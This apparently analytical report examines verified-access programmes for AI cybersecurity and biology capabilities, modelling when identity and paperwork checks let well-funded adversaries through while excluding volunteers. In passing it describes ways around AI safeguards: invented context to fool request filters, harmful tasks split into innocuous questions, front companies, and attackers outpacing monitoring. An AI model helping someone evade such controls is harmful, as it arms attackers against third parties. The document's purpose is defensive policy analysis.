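# Adverse selection in identity verification for dangerous AI capabilities

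## Verified access to AI models and the question of adverse selection

Under verified access, an AI developer unlocks a restricted capability only for applicants who pass checks on their identity, business or purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic began offering verified access for cybersecurity in the first half of 2026, and the approach now extends to biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers that model to vetted organisations because its abilities in cybersecurity and biology could be used for good or harm.

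The checks resemble those a bank runs on a new customer. A hostile state or a large criminal group can pay for a registered company, real staff and good paperwork, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these. As in banking, checks based on paperwork might therefore admit some hostile applicants and reject some legitimate ones. Economists call this adverse selection, a process in which hidden differences between applicants cause the wrong ones to come forward or get through. In insurance, the textbook case, people who know they are ill are the keenest to buy a policy.

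### Why developers restrict by user

Organisations pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester and a criminal can type the same request into an AI model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to repair a program or to break into it. OpenAI concedes that its earlier restrictions hindered good-faith work because of this ambiguity.

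Security work includes many such dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model open to the general public, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited (such as ransomware) to benign (such as debugging). The class that is hard to handle, which Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, includes penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). These activities imitate an attack by design, and Anthropic writes that context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Fable 5's filters therefore aim to block the whole class until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. They also block a good deal of harmless work, because Anthropic sets them to stop anything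 that does not look clearly safe.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that this difficulty is general. A filter that judges requests by their content must refuse some legitimate users and let some adversaries through, wherever the developer draws the line. Training the model to weigh context does not solve this if the only context is what the user has typed, because a user can invent an employer or a good cause. An adversary can also break a plainly harmful task into ordinary-looking questions. Wybitul proposes using context from outside the conversation. The model would answer harmless requests without verification, refuse clearly harmful ones from anyone, and answer those in between only for users with a suitable credential, such as a confirmed affiliation with a research institution. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a similar division, in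 which most users get a model that blocks exploits, while researchers whom the developer has authenticated and continues to monitor get a version without that block.

The argument depends on the credential being hard to fake. Wybitul calls such verified context "hard-to-fabricate", leaves the choice of verification method to future work, and acknowledges that the scheme would create inequities of access. The case for verified access is most open to dispute over how easily an adversary can obtain the credential and how many honest people lack it.

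Two programmes now put the idea into practice. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and currently runs it under the name Daybreak. Anthropic enlarged its counterpart, the Cyber Verification Program, in October, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Both offer approved users fewer refusals on security work, in tiers with rising requirements.

### What a check can establish

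A developer that vets an applicant might establish any of four facts:

- **Existence:** the person named in the application is a real person.
- **Identity:** the applicant is that person.
- **Organisation:** the company or institution is on an official register, and the people it names really control it.
- **Purpose:** the applicant will use the capability for the reason given.

Methods for establishing that an applicant exists and is who they claim to be are mature. Under the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the checker collects enough evidence to single out one real individual, confirms that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and then confirms that an authority issued it to the applicant. At the highest of three assurance levels, a trained agent meets the applicant on site and records a biometric characteristic. Even this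 check gives confidence only about who the applicant is. The guidelines do not cover companies or address whether a person is suitable for a service.

The AI programmes use these methods. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals are verified through the company Persona, using a government identity document, further identity checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a physical photo document and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. To assess purpose, the basic application relies largely on applicants' own descriptions of their security work and how they intend to use the model. Higher tiers add evidence of past work, such as accreditations or test reports. This is indirect evidence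 of purpose, since a record of honest testing makes an honest next project more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Misuse depends on a user's intentions, which no register records. The head of a properly registered firm can hold a genuine passport and still be planning an attack, while a volunteer with no firm may want access to fix a flaw. Intentions can also change after approval, and the approved user's intentions no longer matter if a thief takes over the account. Identity checks still deter some misuse, because people whose names the developer holds have more to lose by abusing access. The deterrent is weaker for someone using another person's name or for an operative whose own government will not prosecute.

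Know your customer, or KYC, is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is, who controls it and why it wants the service. Banks developed it to counter money laundering and terrorist financing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government extend KYC to companies that supply computing power for training AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) made a similar case and described KYC as verifying a client's "identity and intent".

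The rules for banks require less than that phrase suggests. The American rule, as set out in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, gives banks and similar firms four duties. They must identify and verify both their customers and the people behind companies that open accounts. They need only "understand" the nature and purpose of the relationship, in order to build a profile of the customer's risk, and must then monitor the account. The international standard is similar. *Recommendation 10*, as published by CFATF, the Caribbean anti-money-laundering body, requires institutions to understand the purpose of a relationship, obtain information on it "as appropriate", and check whether later transactions fit what they know of the customer. Banks therefore handle purpose mostly by watching what customers do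 after accepting them.

### Companies that hide the people behind them

Verifying an organisation is harder than verifying a person because an accurate entry in a company register can still mislead people about who is in charge. A company's beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls it. A shell company is registered but has no substantive business of its own. A front company conceals the party it acts for and may have real operations.

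FATF–Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) distinguishes shell companies from front companies in more detail. The Financial Action Task Force sets the international standards on money laundering, and the Egmont Group is a network of national financial intelligence units. The report describes a shell as having no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees, while a front is a fully functioning company with the features of a legitimate one. A reviewer who looks beyond the register for staff and past work has some chance of noticing that a shell has neither, but a front may have both.

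FATF and the Egmont Group analysed 106 cases, in which shell companies were a key feature and front companies appeared less often. The sample consists of schemes that came to the authorities' attention, so a working business that hides the person behind it well is less likely to be included. A large majority of the cases involved nominees, people who lend their names as directors or shareholders and are often relatives or associates of the real owner. Nominees are lawful in most countries. Only four of the professional intermediaries in these cases, such as lawyers and company-formation agents, had identified and reported suspicious activity, although the two bodies judged only about half of the intermediaries complicit. Many of the others had handled a disguised company without recognising it.

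This problem has already come up in discussions of AI policy. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observes that founders and staff of spyware firms routinely reappear at new companies once the old ones attract scrutiny. It recommends that governments require disclosure of beneficial owners throughout the chain of AI resellers and business customers, and that they track individuals as well as companies.

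### Two forms of the question

A verification programme can err by approving an applicant who intends misuse (false admission) or by refusing, deterring or blocking a legitimate user (false exclusion). False exclusion includes people who see the list of requirements and never apply. Some errors of each kind are unavoidable, and the companies do not claim otherwise. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards. The charge of adverse selection is narrower and concerns which applicants the errors favour. It has a strong and a weak form.

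The strong form is pool-wide adverse selection, in which adversaries make up a larger share of the people admitted than of the people who applied. By that measure, the programme would do worse than one that admitted the same number of applicants at random. The weak form is a reversal, in which a well-resourced adversary is more likely to pass than a constrained legitimate user. A well-resourced adversary can pay for real registrations, staff, documents and time. A constrained legitimate user is a person or small organisation with a lawful purpose but few documents, credentials, funds or institutional ties, or one in a country the developer does not support.

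A verification check can produce a reversal, in which well-funded adversaries pass more often than legitimate users with little backing, without causing pool-wide adverse selection. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 applicants include 20 adversaries, ten of them well funded. Eight of the well-funded adversaries pass, and one of the other ten. Among the 980 legitimate applicants, 780 have solid institutional backing and 702 of these pass; the remaining 200 have little backing, and 80 pass. The check improves the pool, because adversaries fall from 2 per cent of applicants to about 1.1 per cent of those admitted (9 of 791). But well-funded adversaries have an 80 per cent chance of passing, compared with 40 per cent for legitimate users with little backing.

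In another case, the check and each group's pass rate are the same, but all 20 adversaries are well funded and half of the legitimate applicants are constrained. This change in the mix of applicants is enough to raise the adversaries' share of those admitted to about 2.5 per cent, and the strong form holds as well.

The two forms also require different evidence. Proving the strong form requires knowing, at least roughly, how many adversaries apply and how many get through, which is difficult because adversaries do not identify themselves. The weak form requires only a comparison of two pass rates, which an experimenter can estimate by sending in test applicants of each kind. Neither form establishes how much harm follows, because a programme could improve its pool and still admit the one group capable of a serious attack.

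Under OpenAI's stated aims, a reversal would be a failure even if the pool improved. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company wants to reach legitimate actors "large and small" and presents strong KYC and identity verification as objective criteria that avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access. Objective criteria can still favour applicants who can afford to meet them. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations to sign up, most of which were large banks, technology companies and security firms, including JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The list is weak evidence of such a bias because it leaves out everyone who was refused or never applied. The same announcement also named smaller security firms as grant recipients.

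### Evidence from older systems, and where the comparison is weak

The AI programmes are less than a year old, and their operators publish far more about requirements than about results. A direct test for adverse selection would need the number of applicants refused, the number of approved users later caught in misuse, and an estimate of how many were never caught. Banking, export control and the licensing of hazardous materials have much longer records. Their regulators and prosecutors have documented diversion, the movement of a controlled good or service from the declared end user to a forbidden one. Researchers and government investigators have also tested these systems by posing as customers, so they knew the applicant's real purpose, which ordinary records don't show.

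A developer can monitor how a customer uses a model and close the account, whereas a seller cannot recall an advanced chip or a consignment of radioactive material once it has reached the wrong buyer. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* makes this point about rented computing power, which a provider supplies moment by moment and can restrict or shut off at any stage. Anthropic requires participants in its programme to let it retain data for monitoring, with exemptions for some organisations, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access. In its threat report of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that over six months it identified and disrupted a series of cyber operations by users of its models, including suspected state-sponsored groups. Admitting the wrong customer may therefore do less harm in an AI programme than in the chip trade.

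How much harm monitoring prevents depends on how soon the developer notices misuse. An exploit that a model has already written still works after the account closes, and so does knowledge of an unrepaired flaw. OpenAI warns that it may see less of the user, the setting and the purpose when customers reach its models through another company's platform. Monitoring also faces the ambiguity that led developers to verify users, since an approved tester and an approved impostor may send similar requests. A monitor has more evidence than a filter judging one request, because it can follow a pattern of work over weeks. But the operations Anthropic has disrupted are only the ones it found, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

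Bank accounts are a closer match, since a bank, like an AI developer, can monitor a customer and end the relationship. But a money launderer usually needs an account that keeps working, while an attacker may need a model for only a few days. Regulators also define and revise banks' legal duties. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), for instance, incorporates exceptions for account opening that FinCEN granted in February. AI companies largely write their own admission rules and can tighten them at will. An AI developer that retains data can also see the work a customer does with the model, whereas a bank sees payments.

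Evidence from banks and chip exporters on whether a reviewer can tell a genuine company from a disguised one applies fairly well to AI developers, because they examine many of the same documents and registers. Their evidence on how much damage follows an approval applies poorly, because the three have very different ways to stop a customer they have already approved.

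## Theory: when a costly check favours the wrong applicants

Since 1970, economists have studied deals in which one side knows something important that the other can't see. A developer that runs verified access is on the uninformed side, because only the applicants know what they plan to do with the model. The economists' models show when a costly requirement favours the right applicants and when it favours the wrong ones.

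### Hidden quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality affects a market. An owner knows whether a car is reliable, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, and some of them decide not to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on offer. Buyers then offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

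In Akerlof's numerical version, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. The owner values a car at its quality and the buyer at one and a half times its quality, so every car has a price that would suit both. But at a price of p, only owners of cars of quality p or less will sell, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. Buyers value these cars at three-quarters of p on average, so nobody buys at any price.

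Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. As the premium rises, the people who still want a policy are increasingly those who expect to need it, so the average health of applicants gets worse.

The main burden of verified access is the application, which requires collecting documents, waiting and disclosing information. Making this burden heavier causes pool-wide adverse selection if legitimate users drop out faster than adversaries do. In insurance, healthy people can be expected to drop out first because sick people gain most from a policy. It is less clear who gains most from AI access. A group planning a lucrative attack may gain more from a model than a volunteer who wants to fix a flaw, but a bank defending its own systems may gain as much as the attackers.

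Akerlof also described how hidden quality affected lending in India. Village moneylenders charged between 15 and 50 per cent interest, while big-city banks charged their best customers 6 to 10 per cent. An outsider who borrowed from a bank and lent in the village would still tend to lose money, because lending there was profitable only for people who could easily enforce repayment or knew the borrower personally. An AI developer considering an application from a stranger in another country often has neither advantage. A well-known firm has a reputation to lose, which gives the developer some hold over it, so developers have a reason to prefer established institutions even if they don't want to exclude anyone else.

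### Signals and the single-crossing condition

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked how an employer can identify productive workers when it cannot observe their productivity before hiring them. He used the term "signal" for a characteristic that applicants can change, such as education. To isolate education's role as a signal, he assumed that it does not improve a worker's productivity.

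In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and costs the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. This is worthwhile for less productive workers only if y is below 1, and for more productive workers only if y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive.

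This result assumes that the signal is less of a burden for the people the employer wants, an assumption Spence called critical. Economists call its general form the single-crossing condition. On a graph of signal against reward, each curve joins the combinations that one type of person finds equally good. The condition holds if a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other only once. This happens when the people the employer wants always need a smaller reward than the others for taking on a little more of the signal.

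Suppose a developer requires certified staff and a company registration at least a year old. A state-backed group can pay for both out of its budget, but an independent researcher would have to found a company, wait a year and find money for salaries. Suppose also, reversing the costs in Spence's model, that a requirement of size y costs the researcher y and the group y/2, while access is worth 1 to each. Both apply if y is below 1, but only the group applies if y is between 1 and 2, the range that sorted Spence's workers correctly. No value of y lets in the researcher alone.

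Making the check equally burdensome for everyone would not solve the problem, because applicants weigh the burden against what they stand to gain. If both face a burden y, but access is worth 3 to the adversary and 1 to the researcher, the researcher gives up when y reaches 1 and the adversary continues until it reaches 3.

Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) point out that Spence's model lets people differ in only one respect. Applicants for verified access differ in at least two, their intentions and their resources, and how hard the paperwork is for them depends mainly on their resources. A paperwork check can therefore correctly favour a large bank over a petty criminal but wrongly favour a state-backed group over a volunteer. Its overall effect depends on how many applicants of each kind there are.

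Spence also showed that a useless requirement can last. If an employer assumes the worst of anyone without a qualification, everyone may acquire it, and the employer then learns nothing from it. Employers normally correct mistaken beliefs by watching how the people they hired perform, but they get no such evidence about people those beliefs have driven out of the market. An AI developer has even less evidence, because it never sees how the people it refused would have used the model, and it sees only the misuse it detects among those it admitted.

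### Offering a choice of terms

In Spence's market, applicants act first by acquiring a signal. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies a market where the uninformed side acts first, by offering a choice of contracts, and learns from what people choose. The insurers can't tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. If a stable set of contracts exists, it consists of full cover at a high price per unit and partial cover at a lower one. Low-risk customers choose partial cover because they rarely need to claim, while high-risk customers prefer to pay for full cover.

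Only the low-risk customers lose from this separation. They would buy full cover at a fair price if insurers could recognise them. They settle for less cover only because the high-risk customers exist, and their loss does not benefit the high-risk customers.

Such a menu works only if people who differ in risk also differ in some trait that affects what they buy, and if insurers discover the link. For AI access, that trait could plausibly be willingness to accept monitoring. Letting the developer keep and read records of the work reduces an honest tester's privacy but removes an attacker's secrecy, so it burdens the attacker more, as the single-crossing condition requires. Monitoring still burdens honest testers, who often owe their clients confidentiality, and an attacker who expects to finish before anyone reads the records loses very little.

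Access tiers with increasing paperwork sort applicants less well than a choice between full and partial insurance sorts drivers. Low-risk drivers don't much mind partial cover, but an honest researcher with serious work to do may want the top tier as much as an attacker does. Access then depends on which of them has the resources to complete the paperwork.

*Screening with Disadvantaged Agents* (Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues, 2023) models screening when applicants have unequal means. A school wants skilled students but sees only test scores, which equal skill multiplied by effort, and each student has a limited budget of effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one student has a skill of 2 and a budget of 0.3, and another has a skill of 1 and a budget of 0.8. The skilled student can score at most 0.6 and the less skilled student at most 0.8. If admission is worth 1 to each, the less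 skilled student can reach any pass mark the skilled student can, and will find it worth the effort.

Beyhaghi and colleagues found that a lottery can do better than a fixed pass mark. In this example, the school could give anyone who scores 0.6 a 50 per cent chance of admission. The skilled student needs an effort of only 0.3, so still finds it worthwhile to apply. The less skilled student would need an effort of 0.6 for a chance worth 0.5, so does not apply. The drawback is that the school rejects the skilled student half the time.

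The lottery is poorly suited to verified access. It works because skill makes effort more productive, but honesty doesn't make it cheaper to register a company. An adversary with a large budget could also easily afford to apply again if rejected.

### One rule for applicants with unequal costs

Computer scientists call a closely related problem strategic classification. An institution publishes a rule for sorting applicants, who then spend money or effort to satisfy it. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied the case where one group can satisfy the rule by spending less than another. In their model, each applicant has a true score and can spend money or effort to raise the score that the institution sees. Passing is worth the same to everyone, which limits what anyone will spend. The institution knows how much each group must spend to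 raise its scores, but must apply one rule to both.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the institution wants people whose true score is at least 50. Members of the low-cost group can add up to 25 points, and members of the high-cost group up to 10. A pass mark of 75 would admit exactly the qualified members of the low-cost group, and 60 would do the same for the high-cost group. If the institution sets a single mark of 70, low-cost applicants can pass with a true score of 45, so it admits some unqualified people. High-cost applicants need a true score of 60, so it refuses qualified people whose true scores are between 50 and 60.

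Hu and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally in their model. Any pass mark outside the range between the two ideal marks is worse than one inside it. Within the range, the institution wrongly admits only members of the low-cost group and wrongly refuses only members of the high-cost group, however it weighs the two kinds of error. The result extends to rules that combine several characteristics if the costs of changing those characteristics are linear.

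The proof formally supports the idea of a reversal. In the example, an unqualified low-cost applicant with a true score of 46 passes, while a qualified high-cost applicant with 58 fails. Such reversals happen only near the line. An unqualified applicant with a true score of 30 fails even with low costs, and a qualified one with 70 passes even with high costs. Whether unqualified low-cost applicants pass more often on average than qualified high-cost ones depends on how many people have each score.

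Intent to misuse a model also doesn't lie on a scale in this way. Hu and colleagues' unqualified applicants get in only if they are nearly good enough, but a hostile group with a working business may look like an excellent applicant. If access is worth more to adversaries than to others, they will also spend more to pass, and a pass mark strict enough to stop them would exclude even more of the high-cost group.

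A developer that worries much more about misuse than about refusing qualified applicants would choose the strict end of the range. At a pass mark of 75, the institution in the example admits no one wrongly, but it refuses qualified high-cost applicants with true scores between 50 and 65. Even a carefully designed rule can therefore exclude people with few resources if the developer gives priority to preventing misuse.

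One remedy is to subsidize the group that finds the requirements harder to meet. Hu and colleagues found that such a subsidy can reduce the institution's errors, but in some cases the institution adjusts its rule in response and both groups end up worse off. A developer that pays for small teams' certifications would avoid this outcome if it didn't then raise its requirements for everyone.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) defined the social burden of a rule as the average cost that a qualified person must bear to pass. An institution that cares only about how accurate its rule is after applicants game it sets a higher pass mark than one that ignores gaming. Milli and colleagues proved that any gain in accuracy from moving towards the higher mark also raises the social burden.

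They then compared two groups whose qualified members are alike except that one group's costs are κ times as high as the other's. The gap between their burdens equals (κ − 1) times the low-cost group's burden. If a volunteer's costs are five times a company's, the volunteer's extra burden is four times the company's burden. Any increase in the company's burden from stricter requirements therefore widens the gap by four times that increase.

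Milli and colleagues illustrated the effect of unequal starting points with 301,536 real American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher lending threshold therefore increased the extra burden on creditworthy Black borrowers, at every cost per point of score improvement that the researchers tried. Because these costs were assumed, the exercise supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

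Institutions can choose a rule between the two extremes, and *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a way to control the trade-off when training a classifier. Milli and colleagues also suggest dropping requirements that burden applicants heavily and add little accuracy. A verification programme could start by dropping a document that volunteers struggle to obtain but adversaries usually have.

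Some qualified people don't apply when the burden is high. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) assumes that people apply only if what they expect to gain from passing exceeds the cost of applying. A rule can therefore change who applies as well as who passes, and people who expect a refusal may not apply even if they would have passed.

### Hurdles that sort on purpose

Governments sometimes make benefits unpleasant to claim. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Nichols and Zeckhauser explained why this can be sensible. They used the term "ordeal" for a burden that people must bear to qualify but that benefits nobody. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care.

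Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to someone in need and 10 to someone who is not. An ordeal that reduces wellbeing by 11 units deters the second person, while the first still gains 89. The government doesn't need to know which of them is in need. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that ordeals work better when they are also less burdensome for the people who need the benefit most. For example, having to do menial work for low wages may be a small sacrifice for someone with few alternatives and a large one for someone with a hidden income.

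An ordeal can also select the wrong applicants. Suppose access to an exploit-writing model is worth 100 to a criminal group and 10 to an unpaid maintainer of free software. An ordeal with a burden of 11 on the same scale keeps out the maintainer and admits the criminals. A welfare office can expect applicants in greater need to be more willing to persist, but in verified access, persistence may reflect a large budget or the profits of an attack. A long form could still discourage idle or impulsive misuse, since those applicants have little to gain.

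Nichols and Zeckhauser also considered changing the benefit. A government might pay $5,000 a year to people who report an income of $1,000, some of whom conceal another $9,000. The genuinely poor recipients spend $2,000 a year on basic housing. If the government instead provides that housing and $3,000 in cash, the poor recipients lose nothing. The impostors would have chosen better housing, so the package is worth less to them than $5,000 in cash.

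A developer could apply this idea by offering something that defenders value more than attackers do, such as a model that finds and repairs flaws only in systems the user has shown they control. This limit would do little to hinder a company's own security team, but it would prevent attackers from using the model on other people's systems, which is their main use for it. It would work less well for free software, because attackers and defenders study the same public code.

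Nichols and Zeckhauser concluded that any feasible set of restrictions would fail to deter some impostors and would deny benefits to some intended recipients.

### How a check changes the odds

A simple rule shows what these errors do to the admitted group. The odds that an applicant is an adversary are the number of adversaries divided by the number of legitimate users. After a check, the new odds are:

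odds among those admitted = odds among applicants × (adversaries' average pass rate ÷ legitimate users' average pass rate)

The rule follows from multiplying the number of adversaries and the number of legitimate users who apply by each group's pass rate. For example, if 20 adversaries apply and a quarter pass, five get in. The check improves the pool whenever the fraction in brackets is below 1.

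This example is illustrative, and its pass rates are invented. Of 10,000 applicants, 20 are adversaries, five of them well-resourced. The other 9,980 are legitimate users, 20 per cent of whom are constrained.

| Applicants | Number | Pass rate | Expected number admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented legitimate users | 7,984 | 95% | 7,585 |
| Constrained legitimate users | 1,996 | 50% | 998 |
| Well-resourced adversaries | 5 | 80% | 4 |
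| Other adversaries | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |

On average, adversaries pass 27.5 per cent of the time and legitimate users 86 per cent of the time, so passing the check multiplies the odds that an applicant is an adversary by about 0.32. Adversaries make up 0.20 per cent of applicants (one in 500) but about 0.064 per cent of those admitted (roughly one in 1,560), so the check works well by this measure.

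It also produces a reversal, because a well-resourced adversary has an 80 per cent chance of passing and a constrained legitimate user has only a 50 per cent chance. Well-resourced adversaries make up 25 per cent of the adversaries who apply but 73 per cent of those who get in. The check shuts out about 1,397 legitimate users, 998 of them constrained. It shuts out about 96 legitimate users for every adversary it stops, and it stops only one well-resourced adversary.

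The number of adversaries falls by 72.5 per cent, but harm may fall by much less. If a well-resourced adversary does ten times as much harm as any other, expected harm falls from 65 units to 41.5, or by 36 per cent. If the ratio is a hundred to one, the fall is 22 per cent. As the ratio grows, the reduction approaches 20 per cent, the share of well-resourced adversaries that the check refuses. For a capability that only a strong group could use to cause a disaster, that share matters far more than the average refusal rate across all adversaries.

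### When the whole pool gets worse

A reversal is likely when a check mainly measures resources. Pool-wide adverse selection requires more, because adversaries as a whole must pass more often than legitimate users as a whole. With the pass rates above, changing the mix of adversaries isn't enough to produce it. Even if all 20 were well-resourced, 80 per cent would pass, compared with 86 per cent of legitimate users. For adversaries to pass more often, constrained users would also have to make up more than a third of legitimate applicants.

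The pool is more likely to get worse because many legitimate users give up while adversaries persist. The rule above still works when people abandon an application partway, as long as the pass rate counts everyone who starts. In the example, suppose every adversary finishes the application and both kinds of legitimate user drop out at the same rate. The pool becomes worse than it was at the start once more than 68 per cent of legitimate users have dropped out. If all the adversaries are well-resourced, far fewer dropouts are enough. Losing only the constrained users, a fifth of the legitimate total, would then raise the adversaries' share from 0.20 to about 0.21 per cent.

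People who read the requirements and never apply are harder to account for because they don't appear in a developer's records. A comparison of applicants with approved users can therefore show an improvement even when the check has driven away most of the honest public. A fair comparison would start with everyone who would have sought access without the check, but a developer can only estimate how many people that is.

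The same gap in the records can hide a success. If the requirements deter the 15 weaker adversaries, only the five well-resourced ones apply, and four of them pass. The recorded pass rate for adversaries would then rise from 27.5 to 80 per cent, even though the number admitted would fall from an expected 5.5 to four.

### Deterrence and evidence

Defenders of costly checks can argue that comparisons of pass rates miss much of the benefit, because some adversaries will decide not to spend money and time on an application that may fail. Spence noted that the cost of acquiring a signal can "swamp the gains", in which case people don't acquire it as a signal even though they could. His example was owning a house to look like a better credit risk. A long public record of honest security work may deter adversaries in the same way, since few people would spend years building one in order to use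 a model. But a talented newcomer can't offer such a record.

Whether a check deters an adversary depends on what else they could use. Someone who can download a capable open-weight model, which runs without its developer's checks, gains from verified access only the extra capability of the restricted model. A moderately expensive check may be enough to make them settle for the weaker model, but this prevents only the additional harm they could have done with the stronger one.

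Applications also leave evidence. After an attack, investigators can use a registered company's address, officers and payments to identify the people responsible or find related accounts. This adds an expected penalty to the adversary's costs, equal to the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss it would bring. Honest users face almost no such penalty, so the risk of exposure can restore the cost difference that paperwork alone fails to provide.

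In the reversed version of Spence's example, a requirement of size y costs the researcher y and the adversary y/2, and access is worth 1 to each. If the adversary also faces an expected penalty of 0.6, any requirement between 0.8 and 1 admits only the researcher. At 0.9, for example, the researcher still applies because 0.9 is less than 1, but the adversary stays away because its total cost is 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05.

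However, the penalty has to be large enough. A state-backed operative who is safe from prosecution would lose little more than the front company and the account. If that brings the expected penalty down to 0.1, the adversary applies under any requirement the researcher would accept.

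## Field experiments: researchers asking for shell companies and bank accounts

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested customer checks by approaching sellers of shell companies, and later banks, as customers. They varied how suspicious the customer looked and recorded which firms asked for identification.

### The first round

Corporate service providers are law firms, accountants and specialist agents that register companies for clients. Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards require them to identify their customers and to examine risky ones more closely, a principle known as the risk-based approach.

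Findley, Nielson and Sharman explain in *Global Shell Games* that many countries don't regulate the providers that set up shell companies, so no complete list of them exists. The researchers found 3,773 through web searches, including 1,785 in the United States. They then emailed providers under the names of 21 invented consultants, asking for a company that would reduce the consultant's taxes, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential. In nearly all the emails, they also asked what identity documents the provider would need.

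The standard customer was a consultant from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In a second version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement, which is prone to bribery. In a third, he was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination meant to suggest terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random, so any difference in replies larger than chance would produce must be due to the emails rather than the firms that received them.

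The researchers classed a reply as compliant if the provider asked for a certified copy of an official photo document, partly compliant if it asked for weaker identification, and non-compliant if it offered to form the company without any identification.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports 7,146 approaches in this first round, in 2010–11. Providers ignored 4,365 and refused 747. They asked for full or partial identification in 1,418 cases and for none in 616, which is 22 per cent of the approaches that got a reply.

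The researchers convert these results into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach to get an offer of an untraceable company. It equals the number of approaches divided by the number of non-compliant replies, and was between 11 and 12 for the whole first round. The measure favours providers because it counts silence as compliance. The count was over 25 in offshore financial centres, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the founders of the FATF.

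American providers ignored 78 per cent of approaches, probably because many serve only domestic clients. But of the 660 that replied, 274 asked for nothing and only 62 asked for any identification. Providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada are especially likely to sell to foreigners, and they were among the least strict.

Sending a dozen emails takes little effort, so a customer whom most firms ignore or refuse can still find one that will supply him. Very few developers sell verified access to AI models, and each is better placed to recognise a second attempt than thousands of unconnected firms are. For an adversary seeking a restricted model, the chance of passing one developer's check matters more than the number of developers he could try.

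### Rich countries, poor countries and tax havens

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) examined differences between countries more closely, using emails to 1,639 providers in 176 countries. The customers in these emails all claimed to come from rich countries with little corruption, so differences in the customer's apparent risk can't explain the results. The emails date from 2011 and 2012 and resemble those of the first round, so the study is better treated as a further analysis of that campaign than as independent confirmation.

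Providers in tax havens asked for certified identification in 36.5 per cent of cases, compared with 13 to 14 per cent in OECD countries and 9.6 per cent in developing countries. They offered a company without requiring identification in 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 13.1 per cent in OECD countries and 7.9 per cent in developing countries.

Allred and colleagues conclude that OECD providers were less compliant than those in developing countries. OECD providers were more likely to make offers without requiring identification, but also more likely to insist on certified documents. This is partly because providers in developing countries answered fewer emails, which lowers both of their figures. Among providers that replied, 51 per cent in the OECD and 56 per cent in developing countries fell short of full compliance. Tax havens had a better record on either measure.

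Tax havens earn much of their income from registering companies and have little power to resist international pressure, so the threat of an FATF blacklist may explain their providers' behaviour. Written laws explain much less. Allred and colleagues compared providers' conduct with the FATF's grades for each country's rules. Grades for the rule on beneficial owners accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation between providers, and grades for two rules on checking customers accounted for almost none. An AI developer's published requirements may likewise be a poor guide to what its reviewers do.

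### A second round ten years later

The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches. Providers offered a company without identification in 10 per cent of cases, up from 8.7 per cent, and the Dodgy Shopping Count fell to 10. Full compliance dropped from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, but refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent.

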